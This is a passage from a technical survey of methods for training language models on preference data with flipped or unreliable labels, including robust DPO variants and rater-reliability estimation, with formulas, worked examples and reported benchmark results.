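Such losses differ in their pull, meaning how hard a pair pushes its own margin up. In plain DPO the pull is $\sigma(-g)$. cDPO lowers it by $\varepsilon$, and rDPO raises it by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Because the shift is the same for every pair, neither method treats a suspicious label differently from a plausible one. rDPO pushes harder on right and wrong labels alike and relies on most labels being right.

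rDPO still needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO would need with clean labels, because its error bound grows with $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. That means 2.8 times as much data at 20% flips and 25 times as much at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them flipped. They had removed the close calls from this dataset beforehand. With the flipped labels, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99.

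There is a more direct way to use a known flip rate, which is to write down the probability of the recorded label, flips included, and take minus its logarithm:

$$-\log\left[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(g) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-g)\right]$$

Chowdhury and colleagues do not adopt this loss because its average over random flips differs from the clean DPO loss. But its pull falls back towards zero when the model strongly contradicts a label, unlike those of cDPO and rDPO. The table compares these pulls, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ where it applies, and adds two methods described below. Only the shape of each row matters, since the overall scale acts like a learning rate.

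| Loss | $g = 2$ | $g = 0$ | $g = -2$ | $g = -4$ | $g = -8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| Known-rate likelihood | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| ROPO, $\alpha = 14$ | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

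### Reducing the pull of contradicted pairs

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat flipped labels as rare outliers. Their method, R³M, adds an adjustable shift $\delta_i$ to the margin of each comparison, with a penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$. The optimal shift is zero until the comparison's pull reaches $\lambda$. Beyond that point, the shift absorbs any further contradiction and the pull stays at $\lambda$, much as the Huber loss caps the pull of a large residual. The method consistently learns the true reward only if the number of flips grows more slowly than the number of comparisons, so that the share of flipped labels approaches zero. Luo and colleagues object that collecting more labels doesn't lower the share that are wrong.

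ROPO, by Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, goes further and lowers the pull as the contradiction grows. The pull is

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-g)\,\bigl(1+\alpha\,\sigma(g)\bigr)$$

At $\alpha = 14$ it is highest near a margin of zero and levels off at a quarter of that height. ROPO also learns a weight for every pair. It fixes the sum of the weights so that they can't all collapse to zero, and the optimal weights are then 1 for the pairs with the lowest loss and 0 for the rest. In practice, ROPO pauses training, drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, and resumes. On a summarisation dataset with injected flips, 60% of the dropped pairs were flips, compared with about 34% when Liang and colleagues ranked pairs by the ordinary DPO loss.

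In one experiment, Mistral-7B was trained on UltraFeedback with DPO or ROPO, and its answers were compared with those of an older OpenAI model. As the share of deliberately flipped preference labels rose from 0 to 40%, the win rate fell from 90.6% to 82.7% with DPO, but only from 91.1% to 87.7% with ROPO. ROPO's loss alone, without dropping any pairs, reached 86.3% at 40% flips, so it accounts for most of ROPO's advantage over DPO at that noise level. The gains on the summarisation dataset were much larger, but most of them appeared even without added flips. This may be partly because ROPO also trains on new pairs built from the model's own responses.

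Fujisawa and colleagues asked which losses are redescending, meaning that a pair's influence falls back toward zero as the model disagrees more strongly with its label. They showed that the influence of a flipped pair is proportional to the gradient of its loss, so the answer depends on the limit at the right-hand end of the table. There the pull, or size of the gradient, approaches 1 for DPO, $1-\varepsilon$ for cDPO and $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for rDPO. For IPO, a variant with squared loss, it grows without limit, so none of the four losses is redescending.

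They put Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), in the same group as DPO, with an influence that is bounded but never returns to zero. That classification is doubtful. The formula they give for its loss is

$$-\beta' \log \operatorname{mean}\left[\sigma(g)^{1/\beta'}\right]$$

The gradient of this loss weights each pair's DPO gradient by $\sigma(g)^{1/\beta'}$, divided by the average of that quantity over the data. The weight tends to zero for a strongly contradicted pair, so the loss as written seems to redescend.

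### Hölder-DPO

Training with DPO amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data and the model, and this divergence is very sensitive to contamination. Fujisawa and colleagues' Hölder-DPO uses a robust divergence instead. In the influence function, this multiplies the DPO pull by $\sigma(g)^\gamma$, where $g$ is the margin and $\sigma(g)$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. With their default of $\gamma = 2$, the factor is 0.78 at a margin of 2 and 0.014 at −2, so a pair whose label the model strongly contradicts has almost no influence.

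The loss they minimise in practice is an approximation, which for each pair is

$$-(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(g)^\gamma + \gamma\,\sigma(g)^{1+\gamma}$$

Its pull is proportional to $\sigma(g)^\gamma\,\sigma(-g)^2$, which has one more factor of $\sigma(-g)$ than the influence analysis gives. The pull still falls back toward zero at large negative margins. At $\gamma = 2$, however, it is symmetric, so a pair at a margin of −2 has the same pull as one at 2, and the pull is strongest for pairs on which the model is undecided.

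The guarantee depends on the tail assumption that the correct model would give flipped labels a probability so low that $\sigma(g)^\gamma$ averages close to zero over them. Flipped labels on obvious pairs satisfy this assumption. With $\gamma = 2$, a flipped label at a true margin of 4 has a probability of 0.018, which squares to 0.0003. At a true margin of 0.5, the squared probability is 0.14 for a flipped label and 0.39 for a correct one, so the two are hard to separate.

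The same assumption allows Hölder-DPO to estimate the share of flips without any clean labels. Write $p$ for the probability that the trained model gives to a recorded label. The estimate is

$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{mean}(p)\,\operatorname{mean}(p^\gamma)}{\operatorname{mean}(p^{1+\gamma})}$$

If $p$ is 1 for 80% of the labels and 0 for the rest, the fraction is $0.8 \times 0.8 / 0.8$, and the estimate is 20%, which is correct. If the model is less certain and $p$ is 0.7 for the correct labels and 0.3 for the flipped ones, the estimate drops to 9%. The method then flags the estimated number of pairs, starting with the lowest $p$.

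On the film-review task with 40% flips, 93% of the pairs the method flagged were flips, but it found only about 55% of all the flips. Raising $\gamma$ to 6 brought the estimated share of flips to 41%, and the method then found about 86% of them with 83% precision. Someone who doesn't know the flip rate would not know which setting to prefer. Detection was nearly perfect on Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 had rewritten the poor responses. Such rewriting probably makes most pairs clear-cut, as the tail assumption requires.

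Hölder-DPO also did well with larger models. After training with Hölder-DPO on multilingual dialogues with 40% of preferences flipped, an 8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 63.1%, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 58.0% for DPO, 57.4% for rDPO and 60.6% for Dr. DPO. On the original HH-RLHF, removing the flagged pairs improved every method tested, and DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the uncleaned data. However, many of the removed pairs came from harmful requests that a model should refuse. Both responses gave the information, so these pairs lacked a good option for raters rather than simply having flipped labels.

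### Reversing a label instead of ignoring it

A label that is known to be wrong still shows which response is better. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use this by dividing each pair between three states: clean, flip and tie. Their method subtracts a running average from the margin and divides by a running standard deviation to get $z$. It then computes three weights that sum to 1, in proportion to

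$$\pi_{\text{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau_1}, \qquad \pi_{\text{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau_1}, \qquad \pi_{\text{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau_2}$$

where the $\pi$ and $\tau$ values are constants. The clean weight multiplies the ordinary DPO loss, the flip weight multiplies the loss with the label reversed, and the tie weight multiplies a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. Training starts with plain DPO and mixes in the corrected loss gradually, more so for pairs where one state dominates.

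Subtracting the average can give a pair a high flip weight even when the model's ranking matches the label. For example, if the margins have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has $z = -0.5$. If the three $\pi$ values are equal and both $\tau$ values are 1, its flip weight is 0.58.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons against DPO on average, and the next-best method, rDPO, won 55.5%. ROPO came a close second on unmodified UltraFeedback, with 59.6% against 60.7%, but averaged only 46.7% over all 57 combinations and fell to 12.7% in the worst case. Accounting for reversed comparisons seems to matter, since removing the flip state lowered PLC-DPO's average on four benchmarks from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie state lowered it by only 1.4 points.

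Cho and colleagues recognise that using a policy to assess its own training labels may reinforce its mistakes. As a check, they flipped 20% of the labels and compared flip weights at the end of training. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Training with plain DPO for the first 30% of the run did not change this figure.

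### RW-DPO: estimating a weight for every comparison

PLC-DPO computes its weights from a fixed formula, whereas RW-DPO (Luo et al., October 2026) estimates them together with the policy. RW-DPO gives each comparison a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the probability that its label matches the true preference. As with an ordinary reliability weight, a comparison has its full effect at $w = 1$, but it has no effect at $w = 1/2$, and at $w = 0$ it counts as a preference for the other response.

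Let $m = \tanh(g/2)$ be the agreement between model and label, which runs from −1 to 1. The model gives the recorded label a probability of $(1+m)/2$ and the opposite label $(1-m)/2$, so the probability of the label as recorded is

$$w\,\frac{1+m}{2} + (1-w)\,\frac{1-m}{2} = \frac12 + \left(w - \frac12\right)m$$

Setting every weight to $1-\varepsilon$ gives the known-rate likelihood in the table above.

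With a free weight for each label, the model could explain away every contradiction by setting $w$ to 0, and the data would never correct it. A penalty prevents this. It acts on $u = -\log w$, which is 0 at full weight:

$$\rho(u) = \begin{cases} \lambda u - \dfrac{u^2}{2a} & \text{if } u \le a\lambda \\[2mm] \dfrac{a\lambda^2}{2} & \text{if } u > a\lambda \end{cases}$$

The penalty starts with slope $\lambda$, which is steep enough to keep a mildly contradicted comparison at a weight of exactly 1. It flattens at the saturation weight $w_{\text{sat}} = e^{-a\lambda}$. Lowering the weight further adds no penalty, so the total penalty for a full reversal is finite.

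To update a weight, the algorithm replaces the penalty curve with its tangent at the current weight $w$. The slope of the tangent is $\varpi = \lambda + (\log w)/a$, or 0 if that is negative. The best new weight then has a closed form:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m \ge 0 \\[1mm] \min\left\{1,\ \dfrac{\varpi\,(1-m)}{2|m|\,(1+\varpi)}\right\} & \text{if } m < 0 \end{cases}$$

The policy then takes an ordinary gradient step on the likelihood with the weights held fixed, and the two steps alternate.

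Margins grow as a policy trains, so a fixed $\lambda$ would flag more and more pairs over time. RW-DPO therefore computes $m$ for the weight update from a standardised margin $z = g/s$, where $s$ is 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation of all the margins. Unlike PLC-DPO, it doesn't subtract an average, so a negative $z$ always means the model disagrees with the label. When $\lambda = e^c - 1$, a weight falls below 1 on the first pass exactly when $z$ is below $-c$.

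### One update worked through

The language-model experiments used a cut of $c = 0.85$, which gives $\lambda = e^{0.85} - 1 = 1.34$. Suppose $s$ is 0.5 and a pair has a margin of −1.1. Then $z = -2.2$ and $m = \tanh(-1.1) = -0.8$. All weights start at 1, so $\varpi = \lambda$ on the first pass and

$$w = \frac{1.34 \times 1.8}{2 \times 0.8 \times 2.34} = 0.64$$

The lower weight slightly reduces the slope of the penalty, and repeating the update at the same margin makes the weight converge to 0.62.

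A weight of 0.5 means no effect, so a weight of 0.64 sharply reduces this pair's pull, from 0.75 under DPO to 0.13.

The saturation weight determines how RW-DPO treats the most contradicted pairs. At a cut of 0.85, the method can reverse a label only if $w_{\text{sat}}$ is above 0.173. The language-model experiments used $w_{\text{sat}} = 0.005$, so weights never fell below 0.54, and RW-DPO could remove nearly all of a label's influence but could not reverse it. With $c = 1$ and $w_{\text{sat}} = 0.3$, the same pair would start at 0.71, fall slightly with each update, and reach exactly 0 after about ten more.

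Standardising has a drawback early in training, when all margins are close to zero and $s$ might be 0.05. A pair with a margin of −0.11 then also has $z = -2.2$ and gets the same weight of 0.64, although the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 47%, which is almost no evidence against it. RW-DPO trains with plain DPO for the first 7% of updates, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

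### How well RW-DPO finds flips

Luo and colleagues first tested the method on simulated comparisons, where each true margin is a weighted sum of known features. In one design, they flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, all in pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5. RW-DPO gave a weight below 1 to 95% of the flipped pairs and 0.8% of the clean pairs. PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flipped pairs but also 15% of the clean ones. An R³M-style shift with the same kind of penalty flagged 99% of the flipped pairs and 35% of the clean ones. Dropping the pairs with the highest loss worked about as well as RW-DPO, removing 94% of the flipped pairs and 0.4% of the clean ones. The researchers tuned every method using a set of correct labels, which is rarely available for real preference data.

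The flips in that design were easy ones. When the flips included pairs with true margins down to 1.5, detection fell to 70%.

In a second design, the flips were random, at rates of 10% to 40%. The relative error of the fitted model was 0.381 with RW-DPO and 0.632 with DPO. The known-rate likelihood did almost as well as RW-DPO, at 0.385, using a single number instead of thousands of weights. None of the methods much improved the direction of the fit, which determines how it ranks responses. Random flips shrink the margins that DPO learns but don't push them towards a wrong preference, so the correction mostly restores their size.

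Label flips that depend on a feature of the responses can change the learned direction. When features were skewed and flips were concentrated along an irrelevant feature, DPO's direction was off by 34 degrees on average and RW-DPO's by 32. At a 40% flip rate, both were off by more than 58 degrees.

For the language-model test, they trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons for two epochs (passes through the data), with up to 30% of labels flipped at random. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 compared the trained models' answers to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO trained on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means equal quality, and each figure is an average over three runs:

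| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO, given the true rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO, given the true rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO's win rate with flipped labels was 53.4% to 55.1%, higher than DPO's with clean labels. After the second epoch, its win rate didn't fall as more labels were flipped, but after the first, it fell from 46.2% with 10% of labels flipped to 31.6% with 30% flipped.

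It was much worse at finding flips than in the simulations. It flagged 30% to 31% of the flips and 11% to 13% of the other pairs. Only 24% of its flags were correct at a flip rate of 10%, rising to half at a flip rate of 30%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real labeling errors, since UltraFeedback's labels are far from perfect.

PLC-DPO achieved nearly the same average win rate as RW-DPO (54.0% against 54.1%), although its corrections targeted flipped pairs no better than chance. When Luo and colleagues recomputed its weights from the final model, flipped and unflipped pairs had received the same average correction. This is hard to reconcile with the 73% that Cho and colleagues measured, although the two groups used different measures and the recomputed weights may differ from those used during training. If the recomputation is right, finding the flips cannot explain PLC-DPO's success,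 and it may not explain all of RW-DPO's either. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were injected. They may help partly by softening the training signal in general, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The theory offers little support for these language-model runs because, as Luo and colleagues state, the settings of these runs fall outside both of their theoretical results. They prove first that RW-DPO can recover the right direction and the detectable flips even when a fixed share of labels are flipped, provided that the first fit points roughly the right way. The proof covers a linear model whose margins grow faster than $\log n$, and it requires $\lambda$ to be no larger than $w_{\text{sat}}^2$. In the language-model runs, $\lambda$ was 1.34 and $w_{\text{sat}}^2$ was 0.000025. The second result allows larger cuts, but only at settings where reversal is possible.

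Random flips are also a favourable test, because real rating errors often depend on length, fluency or other features of the responses. The judge was also a reward model, which may share such biases with the UltraFeedback labels. The methods ranked differently on held-out comparisons with unflipped labels. With 30% of training labels flipped, the RW-DPO model ordered 61.2% of these pairs correctly, against 65.3% for DPO and 66.9% for cDPO, which had the lowest win rate.

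## Estimating how reliable each rater is

RW-DPO and similar methods estimate a label's reliability from the margin alone. If the data also record who gave each label, a method can use the rater's other labels as evidence. A label that contradicts the model is more likely to be a flip when its rater also disagrees with the other raters on most items. Most methods that use this evidence build on a statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 to estimate error rates in patient records.

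### Votes weighted by log-odds

Dawid and Skene assume that every item has a hidden true label and that raters make errors independently of one another given that label. Each rater has a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of reporting label $k$ when the true label is $t$. When a rater chooses between two responses and has no preference for either position, the matrix reduces to one number, the rater's accuracy $\eta$.

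Suppose the accuracies are known and both responses are equally likely to be better beforehand. By Bayes' rule, each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by $\eta_j/(1-\eta_j)$, and each vote for B divides them by it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A better})}{P(\text{B better})} = \sum_j v_j \log\frac{\eta_j}{1-\eta_j}$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if rater $j$ chose A and −1 if they chose B. The best way to combine independent raters is therefore a vote in which each one's weight is the log-odds of being right.

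| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote weight | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

One rater with an accuracy of 0.9 outvotes five with an accuracy of 0.6, but not six. A rater with an accuracy below 0.5 has a negative weight, so that rater's vote counts for the other response. The sum also relies heavily on raters making errors independently. If two raters share an error, the sum counts the same evidence twice.

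### Finding the accuracies without an answer key

In practice neither the true labels nor the accuracies are known. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess at one and uses it to improve the other:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each true label.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of their labels that match the guesses.
3. Use the weighted vote to compute the probability that each label is correct.
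4. Re-estimate each accuracy as the average of those probabilities over the rater's labels, and repeat from step 3.

Suppose three raters judge the same 100 comparisons. All three agree on 44, rater 1 disagrees with the other two on 12, rater 2 on 14 and rater 3 on 30. Their accuracies against the majority are 88%, 86% and 70%, which give vote weights of 1.99, 1.82 and 0.85. On the 12 comparisons where rater 1 disagrees, the other two have a combined weight of 2.66 against rater 1's 1.99, so the majority has a 66% chance of being right. Averaging each rater's probability of being right over all 100 comparisons lowers the estimated accuracies to 86%, 84% and 63%.

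After dozens of rounds, the estimates settle at 90%, 80% and 60%. Rater 1's weight is then 2.20, more than the other two raters' combined 1.79, so the procedure now picks rater 1's choice on all 12 comparisons, with 60% confidence. Using the majority vote had overestimated rater 3's reliability because rater 3's own votes counted toward the majority.

Independent raters with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% would produce exactly these counts on average, which is why EM can recover those accuracies. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would fit the counts equally well, and only the assumption that most raters are better than chance rules them out.

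Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels per item, and it learns nothing about one item from another. Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013, extends the idea to comparisons by giving each response a Bradley-Terry quality score. The probability that rater $k$ reports A over B is

$$\eta_k\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

Here $1-\eta_k$ is the rater's flip rate, and $\eta_k$ is no longer the chance of picking the better response. Even a rater with $\eta_k = 1$ sometimes picks the worse one, which counts as an honest choice under the Bradley-Terry model.

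### RE-PO

Crowd-BT learns a separate score for every response, so it can't score a response that nobody has rated. RE-PO keeps Crowd-BT's formula but takes the probabilities from the language model being trained. Because that model can apply what it learns from one prompt to others, one label per comparison is enough.

Let $p = \sigma(g)$ be the probability that the model gives to the recorded order. RE-PO first computes the posterior probability that the label is correct:

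$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

It then trains the policy with the label split between the two directions,

$$L = -\left[\,w\log p + (1-w)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

and resets $\eta_k$ to the average $w$ over the rater's labels.

Suppose the model gives the recorded order a probability of 0.2. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, the posterior probability that the label is right is $0.18/(0.18+0.08) = 0.69$. If the reliability is 0.6, it is $0.12/(0.12+0.32) = 0.27$. In log-odds, the posterior is the margin plus the rater's vote weight, so the model's prediction counts like one more rater's vote.

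The pull on the margin is $w - p$. For this pair, it is 0.49 with the more reliable rater and 0.07 with the less reliable one, compared with 0.80 in plain DPO. For a rater with $\eta = 0.5$, it is zero whatever the model predicts.

Cao and colleagues also apply the method to other losses. They define $p$ as the logistic function of the loss for the reversed order minus the loss for the recorded order. With DPO's loss, $p$ is again $\sigma(g)$. With a squared loss such as IPO's, $p$ is still a usable probability, but the resulting method no longer optimises exactly the original objective.

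Their main experiments used AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback prompts, this win rate was 28.5% with DPO and 35.5% with RE-PO, compared with 30.1% for Hölder-DPO and 28.1% for rDPO. With Llama-3-8B, RE-PO raised it from 40.8% to 44.1%. RE-PO also improved all three other losses they tried on both models, although simple label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two of those six cases.

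None of these runs tests whether weighting raters separately helps, because the data had no rater identities and RE-PO treated all labels as coming from one virtual rater. With a single rater, its objective is the known-rate likelihood from the previous section, except that RE-PO learns the flip rate during training.

MultiPref does record identities, so RE-PO could estimate a separate reliability for each of 227 people. Compared with plain DPO, it raised the win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral-7B. A different AI judge found gains of similar size. This is better evidence for source-level weights, but plain DPO was the only baseline. A run on MultiPref with a single reliability shared by all raters would show how much of the gain came from telling the raters apart and how much came from allowing for flipped labels.

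### The calibration assumption

Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated model, meaning its probabilities already match those of flip-free choices. The model must also favor one option in at least some pairs. Under those conditions the likelihood is strictly concave in $\eta$, so it has a single peak and EM converges to it.

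Calibration matters a good deal. Suppose that on every pair an honest rater would pick the better response 90% of the time, and that 20% of one rater's labels are flips. The better response then wins $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of this rater's comparisons. The estimate of $\eta$ is the value that reproduces this 74%, given the model's probabilities:

| Model's probability for the better response | Estimated reliability |
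|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 (calibrated) | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.74 or less, but above 0.5 | 1.00 |

An underconfident model makes the rater look almost perfect, because the model's own uncertainty already accounts for the disagreements. Memorisation also makes every rater seem reliable, because a policy that has fitted the wrong labels as well as the right ones gives every recorded choice a high probability.

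In practice, the starting value matters. Mistral-7B reached 35.5% only when the reliability started at 0.9. Starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave between 30.9% and 31.4%, which is still better than DPO's 28.5%, but by about 2 to 3 points instead of 7. The speed of the reliability updates mattered about as much. For their main results, Cao and colleagues used the settings that did best in this test, so the 7-point gain is probably optimistic.

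Reliability estimates can be good when conditions are favourable. In a controlled test with a small Qwen model, Cao and colleagues took GPT-4o's labels as the truth and flipped a growing share of one rater's labels at random while leaving a second rater's alone. The estimates closely followed the first rater's decline and stayed steady for the second, though real raters' errors may not be random.

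The posterior for a single label can also be informative. In one UltraFeedback-based pair, the task was to classify a text and output only a number. The preferred response gave the right number, then invented and answered further problems, some wrongly. The rejected response gave the number and a short explanation. RE-PO gave this label a 0.04 probability of being correct.

### Learning accuracy from other raters or from the model

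*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to Dawid and Skene. Its method, RGPO, runs EM on the raters' votes before training, with no input from the language model. Raters can favour either response or declare a tie, so each rater has a 3 × 3 confusion matrix. RGPO drops the comparisons it infers to be ties and trains on the rest with DPO or a similar loss.

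It also gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. A rater's score $q$ is the average of the three diagonal entries of the matrix, and each vote for a response counts in proportion to $q$. If $H$ is the entropy of the resulting split in bits, the agreement is $s = 1 - H$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. The weight on the loss is

$$\tfrac12\left[\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\right]$$

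Since $s$ is never negative, this weight lies between 0.5 and 1, so a unanimous comparison counts at most twice as much as an evenly split one.

The score $q$ has two peculiarities. A rater who always picks the better response when there is one, but never declares a tie, has a $q$ of only 0.67. Also, weighting votes in proportion to accuracy separates good raters from weak ones less than the log-odds rule does. If a rater with an accuracy of 0.9 disagrees with two at 0.6, the proportional rule gives the first rater 43% of the vote, while the log-odds rule gives an 80% chance that the first rater is right. RGPO uses the full posterior to choose the label, so the proportional weighting affects only how strongly it trains on the pair.

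On MultiPref, RGPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 35.6% with DPO to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from the inferred labels. Training on them without the agreement weights gave 37.5%, while using the agreement weights without the reliability estimates gave 35.8%. Using $s$ as the weight, so that split votes received almost no weight, lowered the win rate to 35.5%, about the same as DPO. This may be partly because the smaller weights slowed training overall.

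Part of the benefit may also come from leaving out comparisons that RGPO classes as ties. It classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons this way, against 12% with a plain vote. Dropping the comparisons on which raters reported the least confidence helped much less, with a win rate of 36.1%, so the choice of which comparisons to drop seems to matter.

Huang and colleagues report gains on HelpSteer2 as well, but that dataset has no rater identities, so they used each rating's position in the list, from first to sixth, as a stand-in for the rater. The positions did differ in their scoring patterns, but the learned weights apply to positions rather than to individual raters.

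RGPO and RE-PO produce very different reliability estimates for the same 227 MultiPref raters, and neither set of estimates is a measured accuracy. RGPO's scores average 0.65, while most of RE-PO's estimates are close to 1, with a tail of lower ones. They differ partly because the two methods define reliability differently. RGPO's score falls when a rater misses ties, and RE-PO counts an unexpected choice on a close call as honest. A policy that has fitted some of its training labels would raise RE-PO's estimates further.

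REALM applies the idea to supervised fine-tuning, where raters supply the answer itself, such as a category for a text. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, model each of the $K$ possible labels as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess:

$$P(\text{label } y \text{ from rater } i) = \beta_i\,P_\theta(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

REALM learns each rater's expertise $\beta_i$ by gradient descent, together with the model. With two labels, its formula is the same as RE-PO's with $\beta = 2\eta - 1$, except that $\beta$ cannot be negative. REALM can therefore ignore a rater who is usually wrong, but it cannot reverse their labels.

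Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it on real crowd labels, for which they also had a trusted answer key. In the WikiAttack dataset, workers marked whether Wikipedia comments contained a personal attack. The language model Flan-T5, in its 250-million-parameter version, gave these results:

| Training method | Accuracy with one label per item | Accuracy with all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring who gave each label | 84.7% | 84.6% |
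| Majority vote | – | 84.9% |
| Dawid-Skene, then training | – | 91.6% |
| REALM | 92.4% | 93.5% |

Even with one label per item, which makes voting impossible, REALM did slightly better than Dawid-Skene did with all the labels. But the conditions were favourable, because Ghiasvand and colleagues had used the answer key to select the 150 least accurate and 150 most accurate workers, leaving out everyone in between. REALM's gains over the best alternative were smaller on two other datasets built in the same way, between 0.7 and 4.1 points. There was no gain on GoEmotions, where trained raters of about equal quality had labelled emotions in Reddit comments.

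They also simulated three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and compared these with the learned $\beta$ values. They interpret $\beta$ as the accuracy, but under the formula the accuracy is $\beta + (1-\beta)/K$, where $K$ is the number of answer options, because some guesses are right. On four-option questions, the $\beta$ values that match the three simulated raters are 0.87, 0.33 and 0. REALM learned 0.82, 0.33 and 0.02 on the question set OpenBookQA, so its estimates were closer than a direct comparison with the accuracies suggests. On ARC, another four-option set, it learned 0.71 for the middle rater, far above the matching value of 0.33.

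Two-option questions were the hardest case. On the physical-reasoning test PIQA, REALM's estimate for a rater with an accuracy of 0.9 was about 0.3, while the formula implies 0.8. Even so, when two of three PIQA raters were wrong 90% of the time, making 63% of all labels wrong, the largest Flan-T5 scored 76.5% with REALM and 26.3% without it, compared with 77.8% with clean labels. Since most of the labels were wrong, the right answers presumably came from what Flan-T5 had learned before this training.

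The three methods differ mainly in where they get their estimate of the truth:

| | RE-PO | RGPO | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Comparisons | Comparisons and ties | Category labels |
| Estimate of the truth | Model in training | Other raters' votes | Model in training |
| Works with one label per item | Yes | No | Yes |
| Free numbers per rater | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Example | Llama-3-8B, MultiPref: 36.7% to 41.1% | Llama-3-8B, MultiPref: 35.6% to 38.3% | Flan-T5, WikiAttack: 84.7% to 92.4% |

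The first two examples share a model, a dataset and a benchmark, but their training settings differed, so RE-PO's larger gain does not show which method is better. Each source of truth has an advantage. Other raters' votes do not depend on the policy, so RGPO cannot count the policy's errors as a rater's. A model can be corrected during training, whereas errors in labels fixed beforehand remain, and the policy can memorise them. In simulated tests by Ghiasvand and colleagues, models trained on Dawid-Skene labels did well at first but got worse with longer training.

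### When reliability depends on the item

A single number per rater cannot capture differences between kinds of item, such as GPT-4's weakness at grading maths.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) proposes Reliability-Aware Preference Learning, which models what raters know. The method adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's choice is expected to match their true preference. One natural adjustment multiplies the quality gap between A and B by a reliability $b$ between 0 and 1, so that the rater chooses A with probability $\sigma(b\,(r_A - r_B))$.

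Suppose a factual answer is worth 2 points more than a fluent falsehood. Raters choose the factual answer 88% of the time when they can check the facts. When they cannot easily check them, $b$ might be 0.25, and they choose it 62% of the time. If half the comparisons are of each kind, the factual answer wins 75% overall, and a plain Bradley-Terry fit estimates its advantage at only 1.1 points. A fit that uses the correct $b$ for each comparison recovers the full 2 points. In the paper's experiment, on a task where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model gave more weight to factuality than existing methods.

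Estimating the raters' reliability, $b$, requires outside knowledge of the raters or the task, because their choices determine only the product of $b$ and the gap in quality between the options. A 62% win rate could come from unreliable raters comparing options that differ a lot, or from reliable raters comparing options that differ slightly.

FA-DPO tries to learn item-dependent reliability from the preference data themselves. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, predict each comparison's flip probability with a logistic regression:

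$$\varepsilon_i = \sigma(\omega \cdot h_i + \omega_0)$$

The six features in $h_i$ are the average and the absolute difference of three quantities for the two responses: their length, their log-probability under the policy, and the implicit reward that DPO uses to compute its margin. The loss is the known-rate likelihood with $\varepsilon_i$ in place of a single rate. Training alternates between the regression and the policy.

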